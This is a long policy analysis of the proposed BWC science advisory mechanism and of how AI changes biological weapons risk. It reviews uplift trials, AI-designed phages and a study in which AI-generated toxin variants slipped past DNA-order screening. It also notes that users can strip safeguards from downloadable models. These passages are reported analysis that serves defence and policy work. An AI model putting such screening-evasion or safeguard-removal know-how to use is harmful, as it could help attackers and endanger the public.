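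The route could still cause trouble, because findings written by up to 25 selected experts would pass through the Review Group, where every government could have a nominee. Much depends on whether the Review Group could change the findings or only forward them. Germany had already warned that, under Iran's proposal, the Reporting Committee might meet after the Review Group, which would then be unable to consider the committee's report before the Review Conference. In the October 2025 calendar, the Review Group meets once, early in the year, before the committee. If the Review Group had to discuss the committee's report in person, states might not see it until the following spring. They could avoid this delay by letting the Review Group forward reports in writing.

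### Must the experts agree with one another?

Under the October 2025 draft, all three kinds of body would adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". An expert who disagreed with a finding could have the disagreement recorded instead of blocking the report. Members would only need to agree that the report described everyone's views fairly. In February 2026, CBW Events described the likely result as a "some say this, some say that" report, which many of those calling for consensus were willing to accept.

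Delegates have been discussing what "consensus" should mean in these reports for more than a year. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) reports that the subject came up in August 2025, after the chair showed them a diagram of the mechanism's reporting powers, based on the chemical weapons board. Supporters of a consensus rule regard it as the foundation of cooperation between states. They can also argue that a government would find it harder to dismiss a report that its own expert had accepted. Others fear the rule would give every participant a veto. In February, several delegates and the chair recognised that deciding what the science shows differs from making a political decision.

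Recording minority views removes most of the danger that an expert will block a document. An expert could still reject the document as a whole, perhaps by complaining that it gave too little space to one side. The October draft does not provide for a vote or any other way to resolve such an objection. The risk would be greatest in the Review Group, which could have 189 members.

A report that records every opinion could also be unhelpful. If 24 committee members thought a laboratory method worked and one doubted it, a government would need to know how many members held each view and why the one disagreed. The draft does not require the report to include either.

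In August 2026 the chair set aside all discussion of consensus so that delegates could work on other paragraphs. They then agreed on several passages by leaving open whether to include the words "by consensus". One of these passages says that the Review Conference will decide whether to renew the mechanism. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom called the words superfluous there because the conference would follow its own rules of procedure. On 21 August delegates also accepted, without the phrase, two paragraphs on the Reporting Committee's composition.

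The British argument is right about Review Conferences, which already work by consensus. The consensus wording would make more difference inside the mechanism, for example when the Review Group chose its chair. Russia has treated the wording as a matter of principle. On the last day of the session, it asked to keep a whole paragraph in brackets because it saw both its sentences as connected to consensus.

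### What if an expert hides an interest?

The October 2025 draft would require members to tell the mechanism's chair about any conflict of interest that could affect, or appear to affect, their impartiality. For example, an expert on vaccines might own shares in a vaccine company or take research money from a defence ministry. The chair would inform the other members and could ask the member concerned to stay out of the matter. The bureau could suspend or dismiss a member for breaching the code of conduct.

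By August 2026 delegates were debating a milder paragraph, under which members of the Reporting Committee and temporary groups "should submit a statement of conflicts of interest" to the Implementation Support Unit if any of their activities could affect their impartiality. Germany said that earlier versions had dealt with the consequences, but negotiators had deleted that language.

Ambassador Meyer, who chaired the negotiations, kept asking what would happen if an expert lied about a conflict of interest. He said that officials in his own foreign ministry face punishment for hiding a conflict, but under the proposed mechanism a government would have nominated the expert. He wondered whether states would blame the expert or the country. Cuba agreed that nobody would be able to check the experts' statements, and thought that other paragraphs already covered the experts' independence.

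Russia wanted to delete the paragraph, arguing that governments were responsible for the people they nominated and that it had no such national practice. It also feared that states would make groundless accusations to obstruct the experts' work. India shared some of this concern and suggested making the statements voluntary, so that nobody could use a missing one to disqualify a member.

Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, explained that declarations of conflicts of interest are routine in science and usually mandatory. The delegate said they let readers judge the advice in context, and that a declared conflict often has no consequences. The United States said that the most experienced candidates may well have conflicts and that governments should know about them. Poland's delegate added that the chemical weapons board has a comparable rule, and reported never having seen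 a state abuse it.

Several delegations proposed changes to the text. France wanted members to submit their statements before appointment, so that states could reconsider a nominee. Peru wanted the duty to continue throughout a member's term, since a conflict of interest can arise later. The United Kingdom suggested that the chair of the relevant body could review the membership of anyone who gave an incomplete or inaccurate statement.

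The supporters of declarations have the better case. A dishonest expert might get away with a false statement, but most experts would have no reason to lie, and governments would learn something useful from the honest ones. Guthrie, who has made such declarations himself as an adviser, notes that a false declaration can damage an expert's reputation and lose them future work and funding. Russia's fear of groundless accusations is reasonable, but the British proposal would largely address it by having one person investigate them. Relying on the nominating government alone would not help much, because that government might share the expert's interest. CBW Events reported no agreement on this paragraph by the end of the August session.

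### Geography and gender

The Reporting Committee would have 25 seats for 189 states parties, so at least 164 countries would have no member at any one time. Many delegations therefore want a firm commitment to distribute the seats fairly. On 18 August 2026, Niger proposed describing the mechanism's membership as "reflecting equitable geographical representation". This would replace the draft's phrase "due reflection", which Niger thought would require only an effort and not a result. South Africa, Algeria, Thailand and others supported stronger wording on representation.

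Some delegates wanted broad regional representation for practical reasons as well as fairness. Uganda's delegate said his country has many disease outbreaks, and that he would be shocked if experts discussed such matters without people from affected countries. Panama argued that Latin America, Africa and Europe have different vulnerabilities, which a committee drawn from a few regions might overlook.

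Most of these delegations also wanted a reference to gender balance. Iran preferred to speak of equal opportunities for men and women to participate, while China could accept either wording. Spain said that "gender balance" was already a concession and that it would not weaken the text further. The chair noted that UN members had taken many years to agree on such expressions. Uganda warned that reopening agreed language would set a bad precedent.

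The United States wanted to remove all the bracketed text on geography and gender, and was the only delegation that refused to join a consensus on it. Its delegate gave no reason in the public debate. The October 2025 draft required a comprehensive spread of expertise as well as a fair distribution of seats, and nobody had proposed fixed quotas. The best argument for the US position would be that states should choose scientific advisers for their knowledge alone, since a committee of 25 already has to cover many subjects. That is a fair worry about quotas, but with 189 countries to choose from, states should be able to find 25 people who meet both requirements.

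Pakistan's delegate proposed a compromise at the final meeting on 21 August. Spain objected to its wording on gender, Panama would not accept a text without geographical representation, and Togo asked to return to earlier language. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate asked only that the updated draft include the proposal as a basis for more talks.

### Renewal and the paragraphs still open

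Under the October 2025 draft, the mechanism's mandate would be "subject to renewal at the next Review Conference". In February 2026, some delegates wanted the mandate to lapse unless each conference renewed it, while others wanted it to continue until a conference decided to end it. Because the conferences decide by consensus, one government that disliked a report could block renewal under the first approach, and one government could keep a useless body going under the second.

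On 18 August delegates agreed, except for the disputed words about consensus, that the Review Conference would review the mechanism's work and "decide on the renewal of its mandate". This wording seems closer to active renewal. A mechanism created in 2027 would face its first renewal decision in 2032, after perhaps four annual reports. Its experts would know that any state they had embarrassed could, in effect, vote to close it. The risk that an unhelpful body would survive is smaller, since states could stop giving it topics or money.

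Some disputes about the mechanism had little to do with its design. On 18 August, Russia declined to confirm paragraphs on the bureau, the topics and the reserve list until other delegations accepted a paragraph on verification elsewhere in the report, which the United States was not ready to do. The United Nations' *5th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* records that the chair handed nine paragraphs and one rule about the mechanism to Pakistan's small group the next morning. He kept consensus and the role of the annual meeting off the agenda.

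The small group settled most of what it received. The main gaps after 21 August were the two subjects the chair had set aside, the paragraphs on conflicts of interest and on geography and gender, and two phrases about the bureau. The agreed paragraphs may still change. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 20 August that he had "no doubt" some delegates would reopen agreed text in December.

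Guthrie attributed some of August's progress to the venue. The Assembly Hall in Geneva has small meeting rooms one floor below, so delegates could negotiate in groups more easily than in the temporary Tempus Building, where they had held other recent sessions. The December session will be in the Tempus Building, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

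## What has AI changed about the risk of biological weapons?

AI has made expert knowledge of biology much easier to obtain, and it has begun to help specialists design viruses that do not exist in nature. It is much less clear whether AI can help an untrained person make a weapon. The largest laboratory experiment on that question found little effect, but its participants used AI models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

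A large language model might help people with little training do what used to take years of study, while a biological design tool might let experts make agents that they could not have designed themselves. The design tool is of little use to someone who cannot work in a laboratory. Researchers measure the first effect as uplift, which is how much better people perform with AI than a comparison group does without it. The second effect is harder to measure because there is no baseline if nobody could do the task before.

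### Questions for virologists

In 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's model o3 scored 44 per cent. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 did better than 94 per cent of the experts. Newer models have widened the gap.

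An amateur would probably get less out of o3 than these scores suggest. Experts wrote the questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner with a failed experiment may not know what to describe or whether the answer is wrong. Researchers have to test people using the models to find out what a beginner could do with AI.

AI helps beginners a great deal on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, using eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the problem sets also had scores from experts using only the internet, and the novices with AI beat these experts on three.

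The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the best answers available. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work, despite the models' safeguards. Much of that information has ordinary scientific uses, which is one reason companies struggle to decide what to block.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

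From June to August 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, paid 153 people with very little laboratory experience to try difficult biology tasks. Most were undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the experiment, the largest of its kind. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer, or had lasted only a short time.

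The researchers randomly chose 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that normally stop dangerous exchanges.

Participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. Everyone had received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but nobody taught them any biology. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

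The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Participants who succeeded | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three tasks: researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three tasks: outside forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three tasks: actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
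| Growing cells: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The researchers and the forecasters had overestimated both the beginners and the AI. Too few people finished for the main result to give a precise estimate of any effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected this only about 36 per cent of the time.

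Other results tended to favour the participants who had AI. They succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that success at a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests that mid-2025 models did not give beginners a very large advantage in laboratory work.

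Participants with AI found it less helpful in week eight than in week two, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model. Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

### Was the problem the hands or the advice?

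Some people took the trial as confirmation that nobody can learn laboratory skills from a chatbot. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American policy research organisation, offered another explanation in November 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) examines the AI group's notebooks and conversations, focusing on a planning decision that required only a computer.

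The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made this decision correctly. Only 12 of them (about 21 per cent) completed the task that followed, so the practical work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had attempted a plan that could have worked. Twelve out of 29 is 41 per cent, so the practical work may have been a smaller obstacle than it first appeared.

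The models had often given these people bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and give better answers to poorly written questions. The researchers expect future trials to show more uplift.

This prediction is plausible, but only another laboratory trial could confirm it. People who planned well may also have been more careful in their laboratory work, so better advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41 per cent. The new figures also cover only the AI group, so they cannot show how far ahead of the internet group it would have been with good advice.

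The reanalysis helps explain why Zhang's results seem to conflict with those of the Active Site trial. Zhang's range for the effect of AI begins at 2.63, almost exactly where the pooled range from Active Site ends. Zhang measured correct answers on a computer, while Active Site measured physical results in a laboratory. Better models should narrow the difference by removing planning errors, but they would help less when someone keeps contaminating the cells.

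### Viruses designed by AI

The AI-designed viruses that Ambassador Meyer mentioned to delegates on 17 August 2026 were almost certainly those in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues. CBW Events does not record him naming a study, but *Science* had published this one eleven days earlier, and the wording of the news coverage was very similar to his.

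Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria and do not harm people. The researchers, at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute, used AI models trained on the genomes of more than two million phages, according to Kovac in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. These models write DNA sequences much as a language model writes sentences. The team chose as its template ΦX174, a well-studied phage whose genome has about 5,400 letters, compared with three billion in a human genome.

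The models generated thousands of complete genomes. The team selected nearly 300, made them and tested them on the bacterium *E. coli*, and 16 worked. Nearly 95 per cent of the tested designs failed, though Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) fairly calls the 16 exceptional. A mixture of the 16 quickly overcame bacteria that were resistant to the natural phage, so the method might one day produce treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

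The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* quotes specialists who drew different conclusions about the danger. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, noted that three of the designed phages outcompeted the natural one, and said that the technology to generate fitter viruses now exists. He added that nobody had used the method to make a human pathogen. Simon Jackson of the University of Waikato said that half the working phages had acquired mutations, which suggests that natural evolution had corrected some of the AI's designs. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, thought the risk was lower than with ordinary language models, because scientists must test each design in a laboratory and most designs fail.

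The experiment was an advance in design, but its result is a long way from a weapon. Researchers can easily test whether a phage kills bacteria in a dish, but they have no comparably quick way to learn whether a designed virus would make people ill or spread between them. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* is right that the study does not show AI can design a pandemic virus.

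Brian Hie, a co-author of the study, argues that existing pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce. This is persuasive about terrorists, who have little reason to attempt anything harder, but less so about governments, since a military programme might want an agent for which its enemy had not prepared. Hie also says control over the results is one of the biggest open questions in his research. A military planner would want that control too, and the tools do not yet provide it.

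The team left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, praised this decision in a commentary that Kovac quotes, but warned that further training could partly undo it. They said it was unclear how easy that would be. Anyone can download the Evo 2 model used in the work, so its makers cannot supervise what others do with it.

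### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

A protein designed on a computer can't cause harm until someone obtains the DNA to make it. Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, many of which use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI design tools could weaken this check, because they can propose proteins that resemble a toxin in shape and function but have a different sequence.

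In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening programs. The programs missed many of the variants. The team shared the problem confidentially with screening companies and officials, and developers updated their software. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

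The researchers did not make any of these variants, so the study cannot show how many would have been harmful. It shows that AI can outpace a safeguard, and that the safeguard's developers can fix much of the problem if they are warned first. They will probably have to repeat the exercise as design tools improve. Screening also depends on companies choosing to do it or being required to.

### How developers rate their models

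The leading American developers have their own rules for when a model needs special safeguards for biology. In 2025, three of them reached that point within a few months of one another. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, intended partly to stop the model from helping with certain tasks in weapons development. Anthropic described this as a precaution, because the model's improving test results made the danger harder to rule out.

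In July OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a "High" rating for biology. Under OpenAI's rules, a model at that level could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could give such help. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

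All three ratings reflect risks the companies could not rule out, so they do not contradict the poor results of Active Site's beginners that same summer. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones rated. In September 2026, Anthropic said its latest models had stronger safeguards against biological research that could also be used to make weapons, according to the Associated Press.

A risk report from Anthropic lists the main kinds of safeguard. Classifiers check conversations as they happen, and staff review others afterwards. The company restricts who can use some capabilities and pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It also protects its model weights, the numbers a model learned in training, from theft. Each developer sets its own thresholds and grades its own models against them, which makes ratings hard to compare between developers.

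Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some evidence of how people misuse the models, based on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that five of the report's case studies concerned researchers whose work with Claude could have aided the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable model classes.

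These cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon, since the research was dual use. Anthropic chose them because they were unusual, so nobody can use them to estimate how common such attempts are. But they involved trained scientists, whereas the trials tested beginners. Scientists know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they would probably gain more from the same model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that the company blocked the chats voluntarily and that no law required it to.

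### Models that anyone can download

A developer can ban people who use a model through its own service, but not people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards at little cost. Users also sometimes weaken these safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to a new purpose.

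In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding which models were safe to release in this way. Some developers had detailed safety rules and others had almost none. Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If the gap is still about that long, restrictions on a leading closed model may give governments only a year or so before models with similar abilities are free to download. That time would be useful only if governments spent it improving defences that do not depend on the model's developer.

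Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the worst case by retraining the larger model to be as capable in biology as it could make it. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its High threshold. The test was sensible and the result is reassuring about that model, but it does not cover the stronger open-weight models that other companies have released since.

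Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may offer longer-lasting protection. The research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2025 that this made language models considerably harder to retrain for harmful biology. Their models were far smaller than the leading ones, so the method may work less well on larger models. Inglesby and Hanke's question about the phage models therefore remains unanswered.

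### The case for doubt

Sceptics can accept all the test scores and still doubt that AI has changed the risk much, because they think a lack of information was never the main obstacle to making biological weapons.

Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists acquire by watching others and through repeated practice. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, describes how they struggled to move work from one site to another. Written instructions were not enough, so experienced staff had to come and help. A beginner using a chatbot would probably need such help even more than these government-backed professionals did.

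Making an agent is also only one part of making a weapon. An attacker has to produce enough of it, keep it effective and expose people to it. None of the trials tested these stages, and Active Site's participants also did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory. They worked on separate tasks, some simpler than they would be in a real attempt, so even those who completed all three central tasks had not carried out the whole process.

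The history of attacks supports the sceptics too. In the early 1990s the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin. There is no evidence that these attempts killed anyone. In 1995 the group killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. The Oregon salmonella attack killed nobody. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who already had expert knowledge.

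Guthrie of CBW Events says biological weapons did not become as widespread among states over the past half-century as many commentators had feared, and he gives the Convention a major part of the credit. Earlier advances in biology also prompted predictions that weapons would be easy to make, so some caution about the latest prediction is reasonable.

### How good is the reply?

SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak respond to the argument about skill in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, including that of four colleagues, to argue that the simplest form of biological misuse requires only basic skills. Governments should therefore not rely on would-be attackers being inexperienced.

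Their argument rests on professional judgement, but the Active Site trial gives it some support. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of those without AI managed it within eight weeks. Five of them completed all three central tasks using only the internet. But almost everyone failed the later tasks, so the importance of tacit skill seems to vary greatly from one task to another.

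The difficulty of producing and delivering a weapon is a better reason for doubt. It matters less for a contagious disease, which can spread without further help from the attacker. Many biosecurity specialists therefore worry more about a pandemic than about a repeat of the anthrax letters, even if they think a pandemic is less likely.

The small number of past attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Few groups seem to have tried, so the record may reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of ability. AI could also raise an attacker's chance of success for years without changing the record, until someone made a serious attempt.

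RAND's publications show how much the choice of method affects the answer. In January 2024, a RAND team reported that groups planning a fictional attack did not produce significantly better plans with AI than with the internet alone. The following year, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Models had improved in the meantime, but the 2025 paper also relied on examples of what models could do, without a comparison group. Such examples can show that a model gives useful guidance, but a comparison is needed to show whether people would have managed without it.

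The sceptics were right that test scores exaggerated what beginners could do in a laboratory in 2025. They have much less evidence about 2026, because the models have improved and at least some of the failures came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and mention that future models may work with tools that automate parts of laboratory work.

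### Governments and lone attackers

The Convention is mainly concerned with state programmes, and these trials provide very little evidence about them. A government can hire virologists, so it gains almost nothing from a model that makes beginners slightly more competent. It could gain more from AI that saved its experts time, but experiments on undergraduates can't measure how large that saving would be. If a future programme needed far fewer people than the Soviet one, it would have fewer buildings for satellites to photograph and fewer staff who might defect.

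Design tools also matter more to states than to individuals. García Ojalvo finds the phage study's low success rate reassuring, and it probably is reassuring about small groups. But a government with good laboratories could make 300 designs to get 16 that worked, and repeat the process many times. It would still have to find out what the designs do in humans, which is much harder than testing them on bacteria.

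Lone attackers and states require different defences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of protection. The analysts think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that stopping a state depends mostly on deterrence by other countries. Chatbot filters and checks on DNA orders are ways of restricting information and materials, and the Convention leaves such restrictions to national law.

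The five Claude cases are hard to place in either category. Anthropic did not name the researchers or their institutions, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A scientist at a public laboratory could be acting for a government, pursuing a private aim or doing legitimate research that looks alarming. Other members of the Convention cannot tell which from what Anthropic has published, and Anthropic may not know either.

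## How well could the mechanism handle AI-enabled threats?

The mechanism could give useful advice on AI questions whose answers stay valid for several years, such as how design tools work and which national rules make sense. It would struggle with questions about the newest models, because an answer would usually take a year or more and companies hold much of the evidence. Neither governments nor developers would have to follow the advice.

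### Does the ban cover software?

If someone uses AI to design a virus as a weapon, Article I covers it like any other. At the 2016 Review Conference, states parties repeated that the article covers all agents and toxins, "naturally or artificially created or altered", however they were made. They also agreed that it applies to relevant advances in the life sciences and "other fields of science", the closest they have come to including computing.

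Such statements have some legal force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between its members about what it means. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a conference of member states can produce such an agreement, depending on what the states intended. But the 2022 Review Conference did not adopt a final declaration, so the latest agreed reading of the Biological Weapons Convention is ten years old and does not deal with AI models.

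Article I covers the models less clearly than the viruses. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". A program that steers a drone and releases anthrax at the best height would plausibly be part of a means of delivery. Model weights might help someone design a pathogen, but they do not use it. A general-purpose chatbot fits the wording even less well, because its developer built it for customers with peaceful purposes and its advice is hardly "equipment" in the ordinary sense.

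Lawyers seem to have written very little about how this treaty applies to model weights, so most of the arguments rest on its text and history. If an army trained a model solely to design pathogens for attack, the model would not be banned equipment on a narrow reading, because it does not use an agent. On a broad reading, a treaty meant to rule out biological weapons completely should cover a tool that has no other function.

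The army's government might be in breach either way, because Article I also forbids it to "develop" such agents. Lawyers would disagree about when development starts. A British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but the final Convention does not mention research. A government that had trained the model but made no virus could claim it was still only doing research. That defence would be weak if the government's own documents showed a hostile purpose, but outsiders would rarely see them.

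In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership brought 38 people from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, to rehearse the advisory mechanism, with AI as the trial subject. According to its report, *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), the scientists there had trouble saying what a biological weapon would now look like. A bomb has recognisable components, but they saw AI as "an enabling tool, not a weapon component in the traditional sense".

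Some people would rewrite the Convention's definition of biological weapons. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), written for a competition for new biosecurity specialists, argues that technology has outpaced the definition and left an "accountability vacuum". This argument is more convincing for the tools used to design agents than for the agents themselves, which the purpose test already covers. An amendment would bind only the states that accepted it. A shared understanding at a Review Conference would be easier to reach, but it would still need consensus.

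### Who would have to control it?

Article III's ban on transfers covers only the items that Article I forbids, so it applies to model weights only if they count as equipment. Its ban on assisting "in any way" is broader in one respect, because it would include technical advice. A government that gave a design model to another country's weapons programme, knowing what it was for, would breach Article III on almost any reading.

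It is less clear how Article III applies when somebody publishes a model for anyone to download. Lawyers disagree about the state of mind that unlawful assistance requires. The International Law Commission's 2001 general rules on state responsibility refer to knowledge of the circumstances. Their commentary adds that the helping state must intend to make the wrongful act easier, which some scholars consider too strict. Even if knowledge is enough, a state that allowed an open release without knowing of any particular weapons programme would probably not have broken Article III. A company's actions normally count as the state's own only if the state directed or controlled them.

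Article IV is therefore the most useful provision for AI. A government can meet its duty to "prohibit and prevent" biological weapons without deciding whether software counts as a weapon. If a tool would let people in the country develop a forbidden agent, the government may have to control the tool. *¿Cuál será el impacto de la IA en el tratado* suggests that AI may require new national laws, partly because models could find dangerous sequences that are not on any export control list.

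According to UNODA, Article IV lets each state decide for itself which measures are adequate. One government might require developers to check their customers, while another might rely on criminal penalties for making a weapon. No Review Conference has agreed that Article IV requires controls on AI.

Security Council resolution 1540 is more explicit about technology. It requires countries to control "related materials", which include technology that could help someone design biological weapons, as long as a treaty, an international arrangement or a national list covers it. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies in Washington, notes that countries apply the resolution unevenly and that people can now send sensitive capabilities abroad as sequence data, laboratory protocols or scripts for automated equipment. The best-known control lists come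 from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, and they are voluntary.

Governments can put software on such lists. In October 2021 the United States placed export controls on software that lets certain DNA synthesisers design and build working genetic elements. In January 2025 it issued a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced AI models, except those whose weights anyone could download. It dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

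Diplomats in Geneva are still arguing about a closely related point. On 20 August 2026, the United States proposed text endorsing national controls on transfers of equipment, materials and "scientific and technical information", according to the United Nations transcript. Belarus objected, asking who would decide what such controls covered. The reference to information would matter for AI because model weights and genetic sequences are information. The next day, delegations agreed on a more general paragraph about transfers but left one of its two sub-paragraphs open, according to CBW Events.

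The mechanism's experts could tell states what a tool does, who can use it and what it would take to turn its output into a physical agent. States would need those facts to decide sensibly what Article IV requires. The experts could not settle that question themselves, since they would have no authority over policy.

### One question, from start to finish

Suppose a government asks whether AI tools that write complete viral genomes need shared safeguards. These might require developers, for example, to leave viruses that infect humans out of the training data or to check who their users are. The question fits the mandate because the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft allows the mechanism to advise on "developments in national and international governance of science and technology".

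In the best case, the 2027 Review Conference would create the mechanism and immediately ask it to examine AI-enabled threats. States have not set the conference's dates. If it ends in December, governments would then have 60 days to name their experts, under text that delegates agreed on 18 August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. The Review Group could then meet by March 2028.

The group's four days would allow about 24 hours of meetings at the UN's usual six hours a day. If 100 experts spoke for ten minutes each, they would use nearly 17 of those hours. The group could collect examples of benefits, risks and national rules from every region, but it would have little time to examine test results in detail.

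The Reporting Committee would have more time per person. It might meet in May and September 2028, for about 36 hours in all. If it had three topics that year, each would get 12 hours, or less than half an hour of speaking time per member. The members might find, for instance, that customer checks work for a tool that runs on a company's own servers but not for one that people can download.

If the committee could not judge the technical evidence, it could recommend a temporary working group in May. States could object first to the group and then to its members, and the group would need funding. Its first meeting would also require at least 30 days' notice under the October 2025 draft, or 60 under the wording delegates agreed in February 2026. With luck, the group would start by early 2029. The chemical weapons board's temporary groups have typically taken about two years, so a report within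 one year would be faster than usual.

| Stage | Fastest route | With a temporary group | Slowest plausible route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state raises the question | Before the 2027 conference | Before the 2027 conference | Early 2028 |
| States approve the topic | December 2027 | December 2027 | December 2032 |
| Review Group meets | By March 2028 | By March 2028 | By March 2033 |
| Reporting Committee meets | Twice in 2028 | Twice in 2028 | Twice in 2033 |
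| Temporary group works | Not needed | 2029 | 2034 and 2035 |
| States receive the report | July to December 2028 | December 2029 | December 2035 |

The July date depends on the committee holding both its meetings by June and the Review Group forwarding the report in writing. The October draft allows the Implementation Support Unit to post findings online, so states might not have to wait for the annual meeting in December.

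The slowest route takes almost eight years. It assumes that the question comes up just after the 2027 conference has chosen other themes, and that some states insist only the next conference can add one. This is pessimistic, but each delay has a precedent, since both Review Conferences and the annual meeting have failed to agree on a programme. In a more ordinary case, if a state raised the question in spring 2029 and the annual meeting approved it that December, the report would be due in December 2030, about 20 months after the state asked.

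Any government could act on the report as soon as it arrived, but a collective decision would probably have to wait for the Review Conference in 2032, or 2037 on the slowest route. This is because states disagree about what the annual meeting is allowed to decide.

The rehearsal in Trieste moved much faster. An open-ended online meeting took place on 14 November 2023, and the smaller group met 15 weeks later. But the organisers picked the subject and invited the participants, so no government could block the choice of either, and the participants did not try to write recommendations.

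### How quickly would the answer go out of date?

The two standing bodies would meet for a combined ten days a year, but an AI developer can release several models in a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, and the industry has not slowed since. By the time states received a report in December, the models the committee discussed in May would probably no longer be the best available.

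Research adds further delay. The results of Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models came out in 2026, and by November of that year newer models had overcome some of the weaknesses found in the trial. A committee that waited for careful experiments and then took a year to assess them would be describing models about two generations old.

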